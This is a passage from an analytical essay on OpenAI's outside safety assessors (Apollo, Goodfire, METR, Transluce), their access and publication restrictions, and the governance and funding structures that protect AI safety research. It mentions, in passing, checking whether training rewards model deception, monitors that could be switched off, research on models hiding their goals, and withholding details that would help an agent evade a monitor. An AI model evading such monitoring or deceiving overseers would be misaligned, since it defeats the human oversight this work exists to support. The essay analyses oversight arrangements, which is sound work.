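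Computer security researchers normally allow time for a flaw to be fixed before publishing it, because publishing too soon helps attackers. The same delay makes sense for a jailbreak, but the case is weaker for a finding that OpenAI's training rewards deception, since outsiders can't exploit that in the same way and would mainly use it to judge the company.

OpenAI also proposed that assessors check its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.

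OpenAI announced the first four assessors on November 16. A dash in the table marks a point on which the terms are unclear.

| | Apollo (company) | Goodfire (company) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from OpenAI | – | – | None, by METR's own policy | None, but free computing, equipment and workspace |
| Main audience | The public, through two reports | OpenAI's researchers | – | OpenAI and the public |
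| What OpenAI can ask to remove | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results on unreleased models | – | – | – | Transluce can't publish them |
| Right to describe the restrictions | Yes | – | – | Yes |

Apollo and Transluce are the most useful comparison because both build software for analyzing AI agents, but only Apollo has investors. Their rights to publish are similar. Both accept redactions and can tell readers when one has affected their conclusions. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, it also has explicit protection against redactions that would only spare OpenAI embarrassment. These terms give no sign that becoming a company has made Apollo more willing to keep quiet.

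The more likely influence is OpenAI, which controls the access that all four groups need. The change since 2025 supports this. Apollo Research now has the right to describe the restrictions, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. The old clause did almost the opposite, making an agreement's terms confidential. Apollo became a company in between, but Transluce got much the same right and is still a nonprofit. In both cases OpenAI's position had changed, after a serious incident and with a competitor promising more. This is a weak test because it covers only one developer and two evaluators. A better test would compare the terms that Apollo or METR gets from several developers.

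An evaluator's legal form may still affect whether it takes money from AI companies. Transluce takes no money for the pilot and METR's policy forbids such payment, while Apollo has long earned some of its income from AI companies. However, Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, the details of which aren't settled. Transluce could therefore lose that work if its first report annoys OpenAI, just as a paid contractor could.

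Goodfire's assignment differs from the others. Goodfire will use its own platform to monitor and debug training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and also notes a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't accept.

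Goodfire serves OpenAI first, while Apollo, which is also a company, will write for the public. The difference probably has more to do with what each group offers than with being a company. A tool for debugging a training run is most useful to the people running it, and they could fix a dangerous problem months before a public report appeared. But outsiders may never learn how serious the problem was. Calling both kinds of work "assessment" makes Goodfire's sound more like an audit than it is.

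METR has the most freedom to choose its questions, at least formally. It can sample models from different stages of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the records of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI chose the run, but within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it goes.

### What the restrictions could hide

The most serious limit in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce can publish results only about released models, although it will also examine at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its report could therefore omit the model that worried Transluce most. Apollo Research thinks some of the worst failures may come from companies' internal use of models.

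The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This is a real safeguard, but the committee belongs to the same organization, and other researchers still can't check the evidence or build on it.

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's records and report that. If there were no records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had declined and how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that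 some information was missing, but probably not that it concerned a monitor.

There is a decent argument for this rule, since employees misremember things and one person's casual complaint is poor evidence about a company with thousands of staff. But the rule also gives OpenAI a veto over facts that people know but haven't written down, which are the facts that access to employees is supposed to reveal.

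Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. If several evaluators did the same for several developers, researchers could count refusals and compare companies with nonprofits properly.

### A promise of employee-like access

Critics were more concerned with access than with redactions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who can help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive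 conversation. This rule will presumably discourage employees from sharing information that could embarrass OpenAI.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a grievance, but also knows the subject unusually well as OpenAI's former technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the access of employees and aren't simply hired to do a specific job. An auditor with a fixed list of questions can answer them all correctly and still miss a problem the list doesn't cover.

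OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A company also has ordinary reasons for caution, since Slack contains personal information, unreleased product plans and security details, and a leak could do a lot of damage.

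Both sides can be right, because the program gives outsiders deeper access than they had before but still much less than an employee has. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad the program existed at all and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but he concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

The dispute had little to do with whether the evaluators were companies or nonprofits. Critics wanted wider access for all four, and METR, a nonprofit, didn't get access to Slack. Outside evaluators can still publish findings a developer might prefer to keep private. In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development, and NPR says the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

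## Legal and contractual protections for the research

OpenAI could set terms for its outside assessors because it controlled their access. A group that becomes a company has more say over its future, at least at first, because it writes its charter and negotiates with investors before it depends on them. It can use its charter and investor agreements to protect a line of research or a right to publish. But most of the protections that safety companies have adopted govern who picks the directors, and few mention research.

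### What PBC status adds

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a public benefit corporation must weigh its shareholders' interests, its stated purpose, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure appeals to a safety group because it gives directors more freedom to support research. If they turn down a profitable product so that researchers can keep working on a dangerous problem, and a shareholder sues, they can cite the company's purpose in their defense.

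Directors are also free to make the opposite choice. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and Luthien, they owe no duty to the members of the public whom the purpose is meant to help. Their balancing decision stands if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. Closing an interpretability team to save money would easily meet that standard.

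Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances profit against its public purpose, so researchers, customers and former donors can't sue unless they own shares. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so going public made such a suit much easier to bring. In a young startup, the people with 2% are mostly founders and investors, who probably made the decision being challenged. Such suits have been rare, so it is hard to say how strict a court would be. A PBC must report on its purpose to shareholders every two years, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report. Shareholders can also vote to drop the purpose.

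### Board seats and founder shares

Apollo Research reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board has three seats, so the other two directors can outvote him. If it grows to five, the mission director will hold one vote in five. A sixth seat would add a second mission director and bring their share back to a third. A mission director still sees the company's plans early and can argue against them or resign in protest. Apollo didn't say in its announcement who can replace a mission director.

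Apollo also paid the nonprofit for the intellectual property it took, at a price set by an outside firm. American charities may not transfer property to insiders for less than it is worth, and the IRS and state attorneys general can act if they do. The purchase therefore protects donors' money, which the nonprofit can spend on more research, but it doesn't restrict what the company does with the inventions. The valuation is the weak point, because a new monitoring method has no sales to judge it by and the buyers often ran the nonprofit that is selling.

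Luthien, which had no inventions to transfer, has a charter that lets an outside "Mission Guardian Entity" elect one director, but the company put off the appointment without setting a deadline, and the seat offers no protection until someone fills it. The founders have signed pledges to the mission, and their shares carry seven votes each, so they keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the research from investors, but not from the founders if they change their minds.

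### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. The trust holds one special share, which elects four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the November offering kept this arrangement and gave the seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which decides the other three seats. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no general vote. Outside investors therefore can't replace the board to get rid of unprofitable research.

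The trust has four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but it can fill only three of them freely. For the fourth, a committee of the board can refuse the trust's choice and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The founders control the other three seats, so the employees may decide the seat that gives the trust its majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

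The trust had also let its majority lapse. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. The chief executive could break a tied vote under the charter in force before the offering, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). So for about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought Anthropic was publishing too little safety research could give advice or help elect different directors, but couldn't order the company to release a paper. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That will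 matter more as founders leave, because the founders' special share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

Investors may be able to get rid of the trust. Its designers wrote in 2023, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, and that the company and some long-term stockholders could enforce its terms. The public can't enforce them. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The terms were still secret in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). If stockholders kept the power to amend the trust after the offering, and the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors would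 now need the founders' agreement to change it.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School considers the investors' power a strength, because trustees who could lose their positions won't push too far. In a paper described by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, Fried and Idan Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors. The first was Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. In 2021 its independent directors refused to renew the license of its Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them, gave the partner permanent rights, and later spun off its whole ice cream business. The second was OpenAI, and the third is Anthropic, whose trust has never had a public dispute with the company. The first two cases suggest that a legal power is of little use if exercising it drives away the people or money the company needs, though three cases are too few to show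 that guardians usually fail.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a company that it controlled and that capped investors' profits. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and fired Sam Altman. The board clearly had the legal authority to do this, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.

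The next year, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Former employees and outside experts objected in an open letter, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists the protections they thought were at risk. The table compares that list with the outcome in October 2025, taken mostly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

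| Earlier protection | After the restructuring |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the company | Held. It appoints and removes the company's directors, but its own board may give up this right |
| The mission comes before profit | Narrowed. Directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security only |
| Directors owe a legal duty to the public | Held for the nonprofit's directors |
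| Capped profits for investors | Dropped. The nonprofit owns 26% of the company |
| Independent board | Renegotiated. Most company directors must be independent, but the two boards overlap heavily |
| The nonprofit governs any artificial general intelligence | Indirect, through its control of the company |
| OpenAI stops competing and helps a safer project that is close to success | Survives as a published principle |

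The nonprofit's safety committee also kept the power to halt a model's release, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, the RLHF researcher, joined the nonprofit's board with only an observer's role at the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), since no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge, because companies have to disclose little.

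These terms do little to promote openness. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and the nonprofit can use the company's research, but only in ways that preserve the value of the company's intellectual property. The company must also publish OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI said it expected to publish less in general but share more safety research. The memorandum doesn't specify how much research the company must publish or when. Microsoft got firmer rights. According to Fortune (2025), it can use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until experts verify that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence.

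The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most power to object. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". OpenAI gave up its first plan after both offices intervened, which is the best result of any protection in this section. But it took Delaware's office a year of work with outside lawyers and bankers, and no attorney general is likely to do the same for a ten-person nonprofit. Public officials also have other interests. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

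The memorandum could still change. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gives up control or lets the company alter its mission. Only the two parties can enforce the memorandum or agree to end it. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it to sell shares to the public.

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million, sued OpenAI as a donor. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims after two hours, finding that he had known of OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021 and had sued too late (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The timing was hard to settle because OpenAI had changed in stages. OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit company in 2019, while Musk said the breach wasn't complete until a 2023 deal with Microsoft removed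 the profit caps (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). A donor who waits to see how a gradual conversion turns out may lose the right to challenge it.

### Grants for research that doesn't sell

OpenAI's lawyer also argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury didn't rule on that, but the argument is a good reason for donors to put their conditions in writing. A funder can pay for one named line of research, forbid the company to spend the money on its product, and ask for the unspent part back if the work stops. The best way to enforce these terms is to refuse the next payment.

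Unlike a board seat, this protection applies to the research itself. Apollo's governance work, which philanthropists still help to fund, held up after the conversion. The protection ends when the grant does. Anthropic's pledged 5% of its shares is held in a Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fund's 846.8 million shares are worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund may give to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. That could include research that doesn't sell, but such research isn't guaranteed any money.

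### Keeping results public

Universities have been protecting publication from sponsors the longest. Their contracts typically let a company read a paper in advance, remove its own confidential information and delay publication for a limited time to file a patent, but not block the paper. The National Academies think worries about delay faded partly because universities standardized these terms. US export rules also give American universities a reason to refuse a veto. The rules exempt fundamental research that scientists are free to publish, so a university that lets a sponsor block publication can lose the exemption for that project.

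The university enforces these limits by refusing to sign contracts that break them, so they depend on its willingness to lose a sponsor. Industry-funded researchers in Germany have reported publication bans, which suggests that many institutions do sign. The limits also apply only within the university. When a professor's spinoff hires the researchers, their employment contracts with the company determine what they can publish.

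A university or nonprofit can keep some rights when it licenses an invention to a spinoff. In 2007, American universities drew up nine recommendations on licensing. The first is to reserve the right to use the invention and to let other nonprofits use it. Universities that sign agree only to consider the recommendations, and only 74 members of the main association of technology transfer managers had signed by January 2010, according to the National Academies. A right to use an invention is also narrower than a right to publish. Unless the license also covers later improvements and data, other researchers may have the right to use a method but no up-to-date explanation of it from the company.

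Releasing software under an open-source license is harder to undo. Anyone with a copy can keep using and changing it, even if the company is sold. The company can still release later versions under a more restrictive license. In 2023 HashiCorp did this with Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud computing, to restrict competitors. Other programmers continued developing the last open version under the name OpenTofu. That worked because many companies relied on Terraform and could pay people to maintain it. A monitor for rare kinds of deception might have few such users, and its code would be much less useful without the customer data that the company used to improve it.

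Patent owners can also let everyone use an invention for free. The standard example is Volvo's modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo kept the patent on his design but, by its own account, let other carmakers use it without charge. The popular version credits Volvo with inventing the three-point belt in 1959, but two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented an earlier one in 1955.

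Free access was also only a first step toward getting people to wear seat belts. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt. Use rose after states began to require it in 1984.

The wording of such an offer determines how firmly it binds the owner. A written license is a contract, while a general promise not to sue can be open to dispute. In 2014, for example, Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith", and later explained that this excluded companies that asserted their own patents against it. A free patent license would also not provide access to a training method that a company keeps secret.

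### A ten-person group with an offer

Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers. Six have developed a way to monitor coding agents, and the other four study how models might hide their goals, which no customer will pay for. An investor offers $4 million for 20% of a new company, which values the group at $16 million before the investment. Each researcher costs $250,000 a year, so the research on hidden goals costs $1 million a year. The numbers and the investor's reactions are invented.

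The group could make the company promise to fund that line of research for two years. The company would then spend $2 million of the investor's $4 million on work that earns nothing. If the investor takes the full $2 million off the valuation, the $4 million buys 4/(14 + 4), or 22.2%, of the company. A right to publish the monitoring research would cost less. If the investor thinks publishing would help competitors and so reduce the company's value by 5%, or $0.8 million, the $4 million buys 4/(15.2 + 4), or 20.8%. With both clauses, it buys 23.3%.

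| Clause | Who can enforce it | When it fails | Cost to the group or investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC purpose | Shareholders with 2% | Directors can justify almost any balance | Almost nothing |
| One mission seat out of three | The mission director | The other two vote together | One board vote |
| Mission director's veto over closing the line | The mission director | The company runs out of money, or a friendlier director takes the seat | The investor loses control of half the seed money |
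| Seven votes for each founder share | The founders | The founders change their minds | The investor's chance of ever outvoting them |
| Company funds the line for two years | The nonprofit, by contract | Bankruptcy, or the end of the two years | 2.2% more of the company |
| Line stays in the nonprofit, with its own grant | The funder and the nonprofit | The grant ends | $2 million to raise |
| Right to publish after 60 days | The nonprofit, by contract | Nobody writes the paper | 0.8% more of the company |

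The seven-vote shares would make no difference at first, because the founders would own 80% anyway. If each later round sold another 20% of the company, they would own less than half after three more rounds, but with seven votes a share they would keep a majority of the votes through eight. Investors in large companies seem to tolerate this. Among American technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. But strong companies can insist on such terms more easily, so the figures don't show that a ten-person group could get them without giving something up in return.

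The publication clause should start the 60 days when the researchers send the company a draft, and treat the company's silence as consent. The company could remove customers' data and details that would help an agent evade the monitor, but the researchers should be able to say that something is missing, as Apollo and Transluce can in their work with OpenAI. The clause should also cover failed experiments, which a company has the least reason to publish, and bind anyone who buys the company. Binding the buyer could lower the sale price, because the buyer wouldn't get exclusive use of what the researchers learn.

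On these numbers, the group would do best to leave the research it can't sell in the nonprofit. If an outside firm valued the monitoring method at $600,000 and the company bought it, as Apollo did, the money would pay the four researchers for about seven months. The nonprofit would have to raise $1.4 million for the rest of the two years, but it could keep a permanent right to use the method in research as part of the sale. The company would have $3.4 million left for its product and no say over the nonprofit's papers.

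This arrangement would still depend on the four researchers wanting to stay. The company could offer them shares and probably higher pay, and it would be short of people who understand deceptive models. If two of them accepted, the nonprofit would keep its grant, its license and its right to publish, but it would lose half the people who could do the research.
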